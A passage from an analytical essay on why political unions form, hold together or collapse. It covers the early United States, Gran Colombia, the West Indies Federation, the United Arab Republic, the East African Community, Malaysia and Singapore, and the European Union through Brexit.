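An outside threat can work like a penalty because it makes life outside the institution worse, which lowers P in the repeated game. If leaving the deeper agreement exposed a member to attack, so that P fell from 1 to −1, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. The threshold would rise again when the danger passed.

In the 1960s, the American political scientist William Riker argued that leaders of separate states agree to federate because together they can deter a military or diplomatic threat (summarised in Tesche, 2024, *Fiscal Unions*). The early United States is the obvious place to test this theory of federalism.

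Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress relied on requests called requisitions for money and troops, and each state decided how to meet them (Besharov, 2001, *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*). Requisitions often went unpaid, but Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army, so poverty was not the main reason.

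Under the Articles of Confederation, an army protected every state, including those that hadn't paid for it. *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty and Cain, 1997) uses a simple model of such public goods to show why rational states would not share the costs as the Articles intended. Each state also had reason to doubt the others. Edmund Randolph, a Virginian politician, complained that "the probable delinquency of other States has been the pretext for non-compliance" (quoted in Dougherty, 2009, *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*). Once most members are behind on their payments, so little cooperation remains that threatening to withdraw it has little effect.

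In February 1781, Congress sought its own income by asking the states for power to collect a 5% duty on imports. The request failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), from a collection of documents on the Constitution. A later version, which would have let state agents collect the duty, also failed because a national tax needed the approval of all thirteen states. Congress could not pay even the interest on its debt (Financial History, 2015, describes both attempts).

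Macmillan's textbook extract *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787* recounts that Congress went back to requisitions and in 1785 asked the states for $3 million, four times the previous year's levy. The following year, Congress considered charging late states 10% a year and collecting taxes itself, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group on tax policy. A state that ignored the bill could probably have ignored the late fee too, so the fee might not have worked as an exit cost.

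The states were already failing to pay while British troops still occupied New York City, which they left in November 1783. This is awkward for Riker's argument, because a common enemy kept the states fighting on the same side without making them pay their share. Tomasz Woźniakowski, whose book Tesche was reviewing, argues that the decisive threat was internal. Rising taxes provoked Shays' Rebellion, an uprising by indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786–87, and fear of further disorder helped Alexander Hamilton and his allies win a federal power to tax.

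External danger still mattered to some states. New York had opposed giving up its revenues, but Woźniakowski thinks it gave way partly because it was exposed to invasion and the union would take over the cost of defence. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) argues that Americans wanted security from despotism at home as well as from foreign attack. That would explain why they created a stronger union but divided its powers carefully.

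The American case doesn't show that threat or enforcement can replace shared identity. *The Philadelphian system* reports that the political theorist Hans Morgenthau saw the founding as an event in the history of a nation that already existed. If he was right, the states had a shared identity both when they failed to pay their contributions and when they accepted federal taxation. In that case, shared identity wasn't enough to make them pay, but it may still have been necessary for the deeper union that followed.

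*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money from the states was a benefit of the system, because a government that can't force its members to pay has to offer them something they want. This defence is less convincing when a state wants the army but hopes its neighbours will pay for it.

### Parent's four unions

In *Uniting States* (2011), Joseph Parent looked for a more general pattern across four voluntary unions: the United States, Switzerland, Sweden-Norway and Gran Colombia, a South American republic that included present-day Colombia, Venezuela and Ecuador. He concluded that states unite voluntarily when they face external threats that are "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz 2019, *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*). Each condition makes sense in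 the repeated game. A weak threat gives members little reason to surrender their independence, a brief one lowers P only for a while, and a one-sided one leaves some members free to leave.

Two of the four unions didn't survive. Gran Colombia broke up by 1831, a few years after Spain's main defeats in South America, as one would expect from the theory. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, after ninety-one years. Switzerland is the most interesting of the four for the weak form of the claim, because it is a deep union whose people speak several languages and were long divided by religion. It would refute this form of the claim if its cantons lacked both a common identity and public support for the federation, but there were no opinion surveys in 1848 to show whether they did.

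With only four cases, much depends on which unions count as voluntary. Sweden fought a short war against Norway in 1814 before the two agreed on a union, and the Swiss adopted their federal constitution after a civil war. Schwartz argues that Parent left out valid cases and so biased the findings. His main example is the United Arab Republic of Egypt and Syria, where he argues that internal threats and leaders' personal incentives also helped bring about the union.

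This weakens Parent's explanation of why unions form more than it weakens the idea that a shared external threat helps keep them together. The United Arab Republic lasted only three years, and a leader's wish to save his own position resembles the short-lived motives Franck ranked lowest.

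## Why did the West Indies Federation, the United Arab Republic and the East African Community collapse?

The United Arab Republic was one of more than a dozen unions that politicians proposed or launched in the two decades after the Second World War, mostly in places that European empires were leaving. Parker (2025) found in *The Federation persuasion* that few lasted ten years in their original form. They failed recently enough that surviving vote counts, trade figures and diplomatic cables show in some detail what their members quarrelled about.

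### The West Indies Federation

At a conference in Montego Bay, Jamaica, in 1947, British officials and West Indian politicians agreed to plan a Caribbean federation. According to Country Studies' *The West Indies Federation, 1957-62*, the British wanted it for efficient administration and the West Indians for political independence. The federation began on 3 January 1958, according to the National Library of Jamaica, and joined ten island territories spread across about 1,500 miles of sea.

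The West Indies Federation had a weak central government. It had some authority over tax and migration, but Britain kept control of foreign affairs and the islands kept most other powers. The constitution ruled out a federal income tax for the first five years, so the government relied mainly on a levy on the islands, and Jamaica and Trinidad paid most of it. The small islands had more than their share of seats in the lower house, where Jamaica elected only 17 of the 45 members despite having over half the population.

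Jamaica's leaders feared that federal taxes and a customs union would undo their efforts to attract industry. Trinidad's leaders wanted a stronger federal government but worried that free movement would bring migrants from the poorer islands nearby. In 1958 the federal prime minister, Grantley Adams of Barbados, infuriated many Jamaicans by remarking that his government might one day levy income tax retroactively. By 1961, Birmingham noted, the federal government had retreated so far that it wanted to postpone both income tax and the promotion of industry to avoid hampering the islands' economies.

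Norman Manley of Jamaica and Eric Williams of Trinidad were the best-known supporters of federation, but neither ran for the federal parliament. Each kept the top job on his own island, which suggests that their commitment was limited even before the federation made its first decision. Manley had confided to Williams in 1946 that the fight would be much harder than he cared to admit in public.

Popular support for the West Indies Federation is easy to overestimate. In a 1945 poll by the *Chicago Defender*, a Black American newspaper, 95% of respondents thought it was time to establish a federation, but the poll is weak evidence of opinion in Jamaica. The historian Colin Palmer, quoted by Parker, argues that leaders had discussed the federation among themselves and not with the people. In the 1958 federal election, the opposition Jamaica Labour Party won in Jamaica, although Manley's party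 governed the island (Jamaica Observer, 2018). The Labour Party's leader, Alexander Bustamante, wavered for years and then campaigned to leave. He said that Jamaicans would only exchange subjection to London for subjection to Port of Spain, the federal capital in Trinidad.

Manley agreed to a referendum and expected to win it. On 19 September 1961, Jamaicans voted to leave by 256,261 to 217,319, according to the official figures in *Federation and Independence*. That was 54% to 46% on a turnout of 61.5%, so the votes of about a third of registered voters were enough to take Jamaica out of the federation. In the provisional count that The Gleaner (2021) published the morning after the vote, only four of the fourteen parishes had chosen to stay, two of them in and around the capital. Trinidad, the largest and richest remaining member, announced in January 1962 that it was leaving too, and Britain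 dissolved the federation at the end of May.

Parker blames the result mainly on island identity. People had lived as Jamaicans for centuries, whereas "West Indian" was a recent idea that owed much to intellectuals living abroad. He thinks voters could have accepted the costs of federation if they had felt as West Indian as they felt Jamaican. Franck complained that neither side had tried to inspire voters. Both argued instead about overheads and about whether Jamaica or Trinidad would profit from new markets in the smaller islands. Birmingham replied that these were probably the most important issues.

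The vote doesn't show whether identity or cost mattered more. Jamaica would have stayed if about 19,500 people had switched sides, and either a stronger common identity or a cheaper federation could have persuaded that many. In 1947 federation had looked like the way to gain self-government, but by 1960 many Jamaicans saw it as an obstacle, since Britain was willing to let Jamaica become independent alone. The island had lost its main reason for joining and had little to lose by leaving.

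Shallower cooperation survived. The islands still share a university and a cricket team, neither of which requires Jamaicans to obey a government in Trinidad.

### The United Arab Republic

Syria and Egypt had the shared identity and public support that the West Indies lacked. Many Syrians believed that the Arabs were one nation and should have one state, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had been a hero to them since he faced down Britain and France over the Suez Canal in 1956. In January 1958 a group of Syrian officers flew to Cairo to ask him for a union. Nasser hesitated, but the Syrians accepted the terms he then insisted on, which were a single state under his presidency, with no Syrian political parties and no Syrian officers in politics.

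Both countries held plebiscites in February, and the governments reported that more than 99% of voters had approved. That figure is not a reliable measure of public support. The huge crowds that greeted Nasser in Damascus are better evidence, as is the decision of the Baath, a pan-Arab party with a real following, to dissolve itself for the sake of the union.

The United Arab Republic integrated its members far more closely than the West Indies Federation had. Egypt and Syria became the southern and northern regions of one republic, and Cairo controlled foreign policy and the armed forces. Syria received a third of the seats in the appointed assembly with only about a sixth of the population, but the assembly had little power. In October 1959 Nasser sent his closest colleague, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, to run Syria. Two months later, several Baathist ministers who had expected to govern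 Syria resigned. Egyptian officers took posts in the Syrian army, while Cairo retired or transferred Syrian officers.

Economic problems made matters worse. The two regions never finished introducing a common currency, but Cairo extended its economic policies to Syria, where private merchants and landowners were stronger than in Egypt. A 1958 land reform took estates from landowners, and merchants complained about import controls. Drought damaged several harvests in a row. In July 1961 Nasser nationalised banks, insurers and large industrial firms, and the following month he abolished the separate regional governments.

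Syrian officers seized Damascus on 28 September 1961. They first negotiated with Amer, apparently over reforms within the union, and put him on a plane to Cairo when the talks failed. Nasser sent a small force but then called it off, because Israel lay between the two halves of his state and he was unwilling to have Arabs fight Arabs to preserve Arab unity. Syria was therefore able to leave the union with little resistance from Egypt.

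The United Arab Republic may have collapsed because Egypt dominated Syria, its smaller partner, or because the union hurt officers, politicians and businessmen, the groups with the most power to end it. The original reasons for union may also have stopped applying. Schwartz emphasises internal threats, and the main one for the Baath and its allies in 1958 was the Syrian Communist Party, which Nasser's police soon crushed. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

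Syrians could have left the union for any of these reasons while still feeling Arab. In March 1963 a new coup brought the Baath to power in Damascus, and within weeks its leaders were in Cairo negotiating another union, this time with Iraq as well. They signed an agreement in April but soon abandoned it. In Easton's terms, Syrians could be attached to the Arab nation as a political community while rejecting Cairo's right to govern Syria. Shared identity probably led Egypt and Syria to form a deep union sooner than they would otherwise have dared, but it didn't give them a way to govern it.

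### The East African federation that never began

In June 1963 the leaders of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) declared that they would federate by the end of the year, but they never did. Franck, who also counted Zanzibar among the prospective members, thought the conditions could hardly have been better. The countries shared the English language, English law, a largely integrated economy, and jointly run transport and communications services. Their borders cut across natural, economic and ethnic regions.

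Franck blamed the politicians, calling the failure "a near-classic example of political wrecking" and comparing the newly powerful to the newly rich, who show off and guard what they have just acquired. But Julius Nyerere, Tanganyika's leader, offered in 1960 to delay his country's independence if that would help the three countries enter it as a federation, which suggests he didn't care only about office. Ndung’u (2004), in *Regional Integration Experience in East Africa*, gives the economic reason that Kenya's neighbours feared it would gain from federation at their expense. There was also resistance inside Uganda, where the kingdom of Buganda regarded itself as a separate political entity. Ambition may well explain some of the delay, but a sensible refusal to join on bad terms may also explain some of it.

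Tanganyika and Zanzibar did merge in 1964, after a revolution in Zanzibar, and they are still one country.

### The East African Community

The remaining plan was less ambitious. Under a treaty signed in June 1967, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania set up a common market and joint corporations to run their railways, ports, posts and telecommunications, and airline. The three presidents made up the East African Authority, the highest decision-making body. By then the countries had begun to separate in other ways. Their finance ministers had announced the end of the common currency board in 1965, and in 1970 the University of East Africa, which had a college in each country, split into three national universities.

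Kenya had most of the industry and gained most from the common market. Mngomezulu's *Why did regional integration fail in East Africa in the 1970s?* reports that Kenya's share of trade within the Community rose from 63% in 1968 to 77% in 1974, while Uganda's fell from 26% to 6%. If these are shares of one total, Tanzania's must have risen from 11% to 17%, which suggests that Kenya did not simply take trade from both neighbours. Uganda's fall may also be partly due to its military ruler, Idi Amin, who expelled most of the country's Asian business owners in 1972.

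The members had foreseen the problem and tried to compensate the weaker economies. A country that ran a trade deficit with a partner could tax imports from that partner to protect its own factories. All three members contributed equally to an East African Development Bank, which was supposed to place 38.75% of its investments in Tanzania, 38.75% in Uganda and only 22.5% in Kenya. But the bank's statutes limited it to viable projects, and Ndung’u explains that most of these were in Kenya. Investors also kept choosing Kenya because it was a better location. The Community's rules therefore provided for side payments of the kind Scharpf recommended, but too little money reached Tanzania and Uganda to satisfy them.

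The presidents then stopped meeting after Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in January 1971. Nyerere gave Obote asylum and refused to recognise Amin or meet him. Only Nyerere, as chairman, could convene the East African Authority, and it didn't meet again in the six years before the Community collapsed, according to *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community* (Fossey-Warren, 2021). The paper is a student project based on radio transcripts and declassified American cables, which are good evidence of what officials said but weaker evidence of why they acted.

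The Community continued to function for a while. In 1973 its secretary general told American diplomats that doing without the Authority was an advantage, because officials could bypass a layer of bureaucracy. An embassy official was less hopeful while the governments were "barely on speaking terms". Without the Authority, they had no forum for settling small disputes. In 1974 an argument about Kenyan lorries damaging Tanzanian roads escalated into travel bans and expulsions, and the American embassy suspected that Kenya's president, Jomo Kenyatta, was using it to recover from a defeat in parliament. Each government also became reluctant to fund the joint corporations when it couldn't tell what the others would pay, as the American states had in the 1780s.

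The airline failed early in 1977. Kenya had demanded 200 million shillings from the airline for hosting it, and Mngomezulu argues that Kenya didn't mind its closing, since only Kenya could service the planes. Kenya set up a national airline, and Tanzania closed the border and impounded at least 30 lorries, 60 tour vehicles and 30 aircraft. The finance ministers could not agree where to meet to discuss the next budget. Hazlewood (1988), in *The East African Community*, dates the Community's legal end to the middle of 1977, when its new headquarters had just been completed and the members failed to approve the budget for 1977–78.

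Fossey-Warren concludes that neglect mattered more than any one conflict, because each government enjoyed the Community's benefits but wouldn't take responsibility for maintaining it. That seems right about the last two years, but the neglect might not have gone so far if Amin had not taken power, since the Community's first few years had been fairly peaceful. Unequal gains had weakened the Community, and Nyerere's boycott then stopped the one meeting where the presidents might have renegotiated how to share them.

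Some of the East African Community's joint bodies survived its collapse, including the development bank, a civil aviation academy and a council linking the universities. They required much less of governments than the shared railways and airline did.

### Was the first Community popular?

Fossey-Warren writes that the East African Community collapsed "despite widespread public support" but cites no survey. Other evidence suggests the opposite or is inconclusive. In 1966 E. M. K. Mulira, a Ugandan member of parliament, complained that East Africans were building unity from the top, like people putting on a roof before laying the foundation. By 1977 Tanzanian media were blaming the failure of the Community's airline on the "hyenas" in Kenya. When the Community collapsed, Kenyan ministers reportedly celebrated with champagne. Ordinary people may have valued cheap rail travel and jobs across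 the border, but nobody seems to have shown that they were attached to the Community.

The East African Community might have collapsed even if it had been popular. Public support deters leaders from leaving only if the public can punish them for it, and in the 1970s Amin ruled Uganda by force while Kenya and Tanzania each had a single party in parliament.

When the three governments revived the Community, they explained its collapse in the preamble to the East African Community's *The Treaty, 1999* (1999). They blamed "lack of strong political will", weak participation by business and civil society, and "the continued disproportionate sharing of benefits" without adequate policies to correct it. They did not name Amin or Nyerere. The presidents went six years without meeting, which is evidence of weak political will apart from the collapse itself, so that part of the explanation isn't circular.

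### The revived Community's unpaid bills

The revived Community has lasted more than twice as long as the original and has grown from three members to eight. Trade among them rose by 28% in 2025, to $19.3 billion, according to *Burundi, DRC Top EAC List of Unpaid Contributions* (Nkurunziza, 2026). Yet many members don't pay their contributions. By 28 January 2026, more than halfway through the financial year, members had paid only $21.4 million of the $56 million due, according to The Citizen's *Crisis in EAC finances triggers scrutiny over non-paying states*. Including older debts, they owed about $89.4 million. The Community's assembly suspended its activities in the first half of 2025 and later delayed salaries.

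The Democratic Republic of Congo owed the most, $27.7 million, and had paid nothing since it joined in 2022. Burundi and South Sudan each owed more than $20 million. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, whose quarrels destroyed the first Community, pay regularly. Minde, in *EAC’s expansion has triggered financial troubles*, suggests that domestic conflict may partly explain why Congo, South Sudan and Somalia fall behind.

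At a summit on 7 March 2026, the presidents forgave half the arrears and gave the debtors two years to pay the rest. Ministers were also drafting rules to suspend or expel members that didn't pay, according to allAfrica's *What's Next for EAC Defaulters?* Forgiveness helps debtors catch up, but it also shows the members that paid on time that they could have waited. The threat of suspension will be credible only if the other members are willing to shut out a large market. The existing treaty already allowed sanctions, but governments had seldom used them.

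From July 2026, half of each member's contribution depends on the size of its economy, so the poorer members owe less. Said's *Tanzania clears EAC contributions* (2026) reported that Tanzania had paid its full share for 2026–27 by late August. But Africa Intelligence's *New wave of turmoil paralyses East African Community* (2026) reported that in October the Community was still in debt and had failed to stabilise its finances. The presidents had also decided that national parliaments should pay the regional assembly's members from December 2027. Kenya, one of the reliable payers, asked them to reconsider because the change would need a treaty amendment that every member would have to ratify, according to The Standard's *Kenya seeks review of EALA pay directive*.

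The members keep trading because trade benefits each of them directly, but the secretariat and the assembly serve everyone, including those that don't pay.

### Central Africa and Singapore

The Central African Federation of 1953–63, whose unequal spending and growth Birmingham described, is a different kind of failure because most of its population never consented to it. Britain created it from Southern Rhodesia, Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland. Its assembly reserved six of its 35 seats for Africans and three for Europeans charged with defending African interests. An electorate that was 98% white chose two of the six African members, and colonial governors appointed the other four. Godfrey Huggins, the federation's first prime minister, compared the official "partnership" between the races to that between a horse and its rider. In 1960 a British advisory commission found the federation so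 unpopular that it recommended dropping the word "Federation" from the name.

British power held this union together. When Britain allowed more representative politics in the two northern territories, the new African leaders wanted to leave, and Britain let them. The case shows that a union without shared identity or consent can last while an outside authority enforces it, but can collapse when that authority loses interest.

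Malaysia is a better test of whether a common enemy can substitute for a common identity. The country was formed in September 1963, when Malaya merged with Singapore and two British territories in Borneo. Most of Singapore's people were Chinese, and adding them would have made the Chinese population about as large as Malaya's 3.5 million Malays. Malaya's prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, accepted Singapore only on the condition that the Borneo territories also joined, to offset its Chinese population. Singapore's voters had approved the merger in 1962, but the ballot offered three versions of the merger and no option to reject it.

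Indonesia opposed the creation of Malaysia and had declared a policy of "confrontation" months before the federation began. In the summer of 1964, Malays and Chinese fought in the streets of Singapore while skirmishes continued on the Borneo border. Singapore left the federation on 9 August 1965. Birmingham called it an expulsion. Parker quotes the historians Barbara and Leonard Andaya, who think the threat of communal violence was the crucial factor in the government's decision.

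The confrontation with Indonesia was still going on when Malaysia and Singapore separated, so an active outside threat wasn't enough to keep the union whole. This is a problem for Parent's theory but doesn't refute it, because British forces defended both Malaysia and Singapore, and separating left neither of them alone against Indonesia. The prospect of losses from a breakup can restrain only the member that would suffer them. Singapore had more to lose because it depended on the mainland for water and markets, but leaders in Kuala Lumpur made the decision, and they believed that keeping Singapore was more dangerous than losing it.

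### Identity or unequal gains?

Parker concludes from the West Indies and Malaysia that the postwar federations had several fatal flaws, and that the decisive one was ethnopolitical identity, meaning people's attachment to an ethnic group or island that they wanted to govern itself. Cold War strategy better explains why outsiders backed these federations than why the federations broke up. Distance over water can't be the main cause, since the Central African Federation also collapsed, though it was a single block of land. Parker thinks compromise failed because people had never settled who belonged to the nation, though he grants that designing a constitution was perhaps the hardest task.

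Parker's argument works best for Singapore, where disputes about citizenship and ethnic balance ran through the negotiations and violence broke out along the same divisions. It is less convincing for East Africa, where presidents who had little need to consult their populations were mostly responsible for the failure. Parker relies mainly on British and American archives and says research in local ones is still needed. The historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, whom he quotes, suggest that national feeling was as much a result of these failures as a cause. For example, Jamaicans may have become more attached to Jamaica because politicians spent three years telling them how the federation was hurting them.

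Explanations based on unequal gains have a different weakness, which is that they can predict opposite outcomes. Poor members should want to leave if a rich member attracts all the factories, but the rich member should want to leave if it has to subsidise the others. Nyasaland, which was poor, left its federation, and so did Jamaica and Trinidad, the richest islands in theirs. Kenya gained the most from East African trade, but it set up its own airline, and some of its ministers were apparently glad when the Community ended. Each departure makes sense afterwards, but predicting it would require comparing what each member gets inside the union with what it expects to get outside. Birmingham proposed roughly that comparison, and it fits Jamaica's choice to leave once Britain had offered the island independence on its own.

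Weak shared identity and an unfair deal also reinforce each other. Members that feel little for one another are less willing to wait for a fairer deal, and an unfair deal gives them less reason to develop fellow feeling. We can separate the two effects only where one is present without the other. The United Arab Republic comes closest to such a case, because its members shared a strong identity but important groups lost heavily, and those losses outweighed the shared identity.

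The table scores all five unions. The scores are rough judgments from the histories above and not measurements, especially for public support.

| Union | Shared identity | Public support | Distribution of gains | Outside threat | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Indies Federation | Weak | Divided in Jamaica, uncertain elsewhere | Richer islands expected to subsidise the rest | Low | Low once Britain accepted separate independence |
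| United Arab Republic | Strong | High in 1958, uncertain by 1961 | Syrian officers, merchants and landowners lost | Moderate | Low, because Egypt didn't fight |
| East African Community | Weak | Unknown | Kenya gained most | Low | Moderate, through lost trade and transport |
| Central African Federation | Very weak | African majority opposed | Southern Rhodesia gained most | Low | High until Britain stopped enforcing it |
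| Malaysia with Singapore | Weak | Uncertain | Mainly a dispute over political power | High | High for Singapore, lower for Kuala Lumpur |

Four of the five cases score weak or worse on shared identity, but this isn't strong evidence that unions need it, because we included only unions that failed. The table would be the same whether forty other unions with weak identity had survived, making the failures four out of 44, or none had, making them four out of four. Franck's book has the same limitation, since all four of its studies were of unions that had failed or, in East Africa, never started. Nigeria and India, both diverse federations that Britain left behind, would have made useful comparisons.

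Failed unions can show that something wasn't enough to hold members together. The United Arab Republic broke up despite a strong shared identity, and Singapore and Malaysia separated despite facing an active enemy. But learning what a union needs requires looking at unions that nearly broke up and survived. In 1998, about 62% of voters on the Caribbean island of Nevis chose to leave its federation with St Kitts, a larger share than voted to leave the West Indies Federation in Jamaica in 1961. The constitution required two-thirds, so Nevis stayed, and it is still a member.

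## How has the European Union lasted with a weak common identity?

The European Union has survived several crises that might have broken it up, and only one member state has ever left. Its 27 members have 24 official languages but obey common laws, which is hard to explain if deep institutions need a shared identity. Britain's exit also challenges the view that interest and enforcement are enough, because more than two-fifths of British exports went to the other members when it left.

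### Deep law, small budget

EU law overrides national law where the two conflict, and ordinary national courts apply it. A company in Lyon can ask a French court to enforce European rules against the French government. Twenty-one members have also given up their own currencies for the euro. On a scale from forum to federation, the Union is therefore much closer to a federation than an inspectorate is.

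The European Union spends about 1% of its members' combined national income, whereas the US federal government spends more than a fifth of America's. Tesche notes that the Union cannot tax and still relies on a requisition system like that of the early American Congress. Any request for extra money sets off bargaining, which slows the response to emergencies.

Unlike the American states, though, EU members nearly always pay. Britain protested loudly in 2014 at an unexpected bill for €2.1 billion, then paid it in two instalments the following year. A contribution of around 1% is fairly easy to bear, and a government that withheld it would face interest charges and a court case, and would annoy partners whose votes it needed on other matters.

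### How European do Europeans feel?

In March and April 2026, three-quarters of EU citizens said they felt they were citizens of the Union (European Commission, *Standard Eurobarometer 105*, 2026). The share ranged from 92% in Luxembourg to 56% in Greece. But people who "definitely" feel this way are a minority almost everywhere (Pagnoncelli, *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection*, 2026).

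In an older Eurobarometer question, people say whether they see themselves as only French, for example, or also as European. In the 2010s, between about a third and just under half chose only their nationality, and most of the rest put their nationality first and Europe second. Researchers in the EUDENTIFY project think most work on European identity relies too heavily on this one question, and they have built a new measure. Neither Eurobarometer question measures whether people would accept sacrifices for other members, so a Finn who reports feeling European may still object to paying for Spanish pensions.

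Public support for the Union is stronger than shared identity. In the 2026 survey, 51% of citizens trusted the Union and 43% did not, while 37% trusted their national government. A year earlier, trust in the Union was 52%, the highest since 2007, according to German Missions in Canada's *Europe Today*. In May 2025, 73% said their country had benefited from membership, and the reasons they gave most often were peace and security, cooperation between members, and economic growth (European Parliament's *EU-wide survey*).

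Much of this looks like specific support, which depends on results. In France, trust in the Union rose by 11 points in six months, to 38%, while trust in the national government rose by 12 points, to 21%. Diffuse support should not grow that quickly, and the French may have become less gloomy about politics in general. Pagnoncelli, using the same survey, warned of a significant decline in French confidence, so these figures are easy to misread.

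The Union therefore has a weak common identity but fairly wide public support. Its survival counts against the view that a deep institution must have a strong shared identity, but doesn't refute the weaker claim that such an institution needs either shared identity or public support.

### Permissive consensus and constraining dissensus

For decades, governments, officials and interest groups negotiated the treaties and rarely asked European citizens what they thought. They could count on what openDemocracy describes as a basic level of unexpressed support. Scholars call this the permissive consensus.

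The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that the public's "permissive consensus" on integration had given way to a "constraining dissensus". Once European questions entered elections and referendums, the decisive factor became the preferences of voters and parties, which identity did much to shape. Earlier theories had concentrated on the economic benefits that governments or interest groups sought. Hooghe and Marks called their theory "postfunctionalist" because they doubted that integration would always follow those benefits.

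Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, set out how this works:

1. Countries become more dependent on one another, which creates pressure for common rules that existing institutions can't supply.
2. Leaders either settle the matter among themselves or lose control of it to parties, newspapers and voters. This depends partly on the stakes, but more on whether somebody is able to make it a political issue.
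3. If it reaches voters, those with an exclusive attachment to their nation are the most likely to object. Nationalist parties win their votes, and governments have less room to compromise.

The theory treats exclusive national identity as the problem, not national pride itself. A proud Dane who also feels European may be happy with the Union.

Hooghe and Marks also described the Union as an extraordinarily incomplete contract. Governments can specify an agreement on oil-tanker safety quite precisely, but an agreement that gives an institution broad authority over the economy has to leave many questions open, and members then argue about what they agreed to. Identity therefore probably matters more in a deep, broad institution than in one with a narrow technical task.

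Attention to European politics is still fairly low. Only 17% of EU citizens told the European Commission in 2026 that they often discuss it with friends or relatives, and 30% said they never do. For national politics, the figures were 26% and 19%. In France, nearly half said they never discuss European politics.

### The votes of 1992 and 2005

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the Union and committed most of its members to a single currency. Danish voters rejected it that June, with 50.7% against. French voters approved it in September by only 51% to 49%. The other governments then let Denmark stay out of the currency, common defence and some other policies, and Danes accepted the treaty in a second vote in 1993.

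In 2005, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. Governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007. The French and Dutch parliaments ratified that treaty without a referendum.

These votes are stronger evidence that the permissive consensus had ended than that identity decides how people vote. French opponents of the constitution most often told pollsters they were worried about jobs and the economy. Dutch opponents most often complained that they had too little information, and considerably fewer cited loss of sovereignty.

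It is also unclear how much the dissensus constrained anyone. Hodson and Puetter (2019) observe that integration intensified after Maastricht and argue that mainstream governing parties found ways around public opposition. Andrew Moravcsik also argues that political quarrels over Europe have little effect on policy. Hooghe and Marks replied in *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us* (2019) that nationalist parties have had a marked effect on the Union.

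The votes delayed the treaties and led to exemptions, but they did not reverse integration. Some of the exemptions have lasted. In 2026, 73% of Danes trusted the Union, yet 57% opposed the single currency, so trust in the Union doesn't necessarily make people willing to commit further. But in 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two-thirds of Danish voters chose to end their country's defence exemption.

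### More power during the euro crisis

The euro crisis tested whether the Union could impose heavy losses on its members. Countries that joined the euro had given up control of their interest rates and exchange rates, but the treaties provided no common fund to help a member in trouble. After the financial crash of 2008, Greece was close to bankruptcy, and Ireland, Portugal and Spain also needed help.

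Few voters wanted the remedies for the euro crisis, which required northern Europeans to lend money and southern Europeans to accept spending cuts in return, and both groups resented it. Hooghe and Marks argue that governments were so afraid of nationalist opposition at home that they acted too late, did too little, and nearly lost the currency. A common system of taxes and spending was politically impossible, so governments treated the crisis as a matter of regulation and left much of it to unelected bodies, above all the European Central Bank. In 2012 the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. By the end of the crisis, the Union had gained powers to supervise large banks and monitor national budgets more closely.

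Greece is the clearest example of a member that stayed despite its losses. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of a new rescue loan. Banks were shut at the time, and people could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. About a week later, the government accepted terms at least as harsh, because the alternative was probably leaving the euro. In 2026, Greeks were still among the least attached to the Union, and 61% distrusted it.

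The Greek case comes close to disproving the idea that those who lose a decision comply only if they accept the group's right to decide or expect to win later. But polls in 2015 showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so they objected to the terms more than to membership. Harsh terms also don't always destroy trust. Portugal took a rescue loan too, and by 2026, 79% of its people trusted the Union, the highest share of any member.

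Public support can also follow a commitment instead of preceding it. When Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, recent polling put support for the currency there at 42%. By spring, support had risen to 55%, though the increase may not last.

### Why Britain left

Britain voted to leave on 23 June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%. Prime Minister David Cameron, who expected voters to choose to stay, had promised the referendum to hold off the UK Independence Party and calm a rebellion within his Conservative Party.

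Hooghe and Marks see the Brexit referendum campaign as strong evidence for their theory. Supporters of membership warned about the economy and avoided any mention of European identity. Opponents talked about national self-government and promised more money for the health service. They said little about trade, apart from promising new deals with Commonwealth countries. Hooghe and Marks consider immigration the decisive issue. A poll commissioned by the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft surveyed about 12,000 people on the day of the vote. Of those who voted Leave, 49% said their main reason was that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain, and a third named control over immigration and borders.

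Economic motives are hard to rule out, because some voters opposed immigration for fear of lower wages or crowded schools. A 2017 YouGov poll provides better evidence. In it, 61% of Leave voters said significant damage to the British economy would be a price worth paying for leaving the EU. Some might have answered differently if they had expected to lose their own jobs, but the vote is still hard to explain by economic interest alone.

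Britain's exit from the European Union was a setback for theories based on economic interest. In 2016, Moravcsik called the exit "illusory" and expected it to make little practical difference to Britain's relationship with the Union. Other scholars thought that trade would keep the country under European rules for the foreseeable future. Britain sent 43.4% of its exports to the Union in 2016 and bought 53.3% of its imports there. It still left the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020, although Northern Ireland continues to follow some European rules on goods. Britain's official forecaster has assumed that leaving will eventually make productivity about 4% lower than if the country had stayed.

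Leaving the European Union had a high cost for Britain, but it was easier than it would have been for most members. Britain had its own currency, so leaving didn't threaten its banks or change the value of its debts. Greece uses the euro, and its costs would have been far higher. Britain had also never joined the passport-free travel area, and it paid more into the European budget than it received.

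### What kept the others in

The other members would lose free access to the single market if they left, as Britain did. The poorer ones in central and eastern Europe would also lose money, since they receive more from the EU budget than they pay in.

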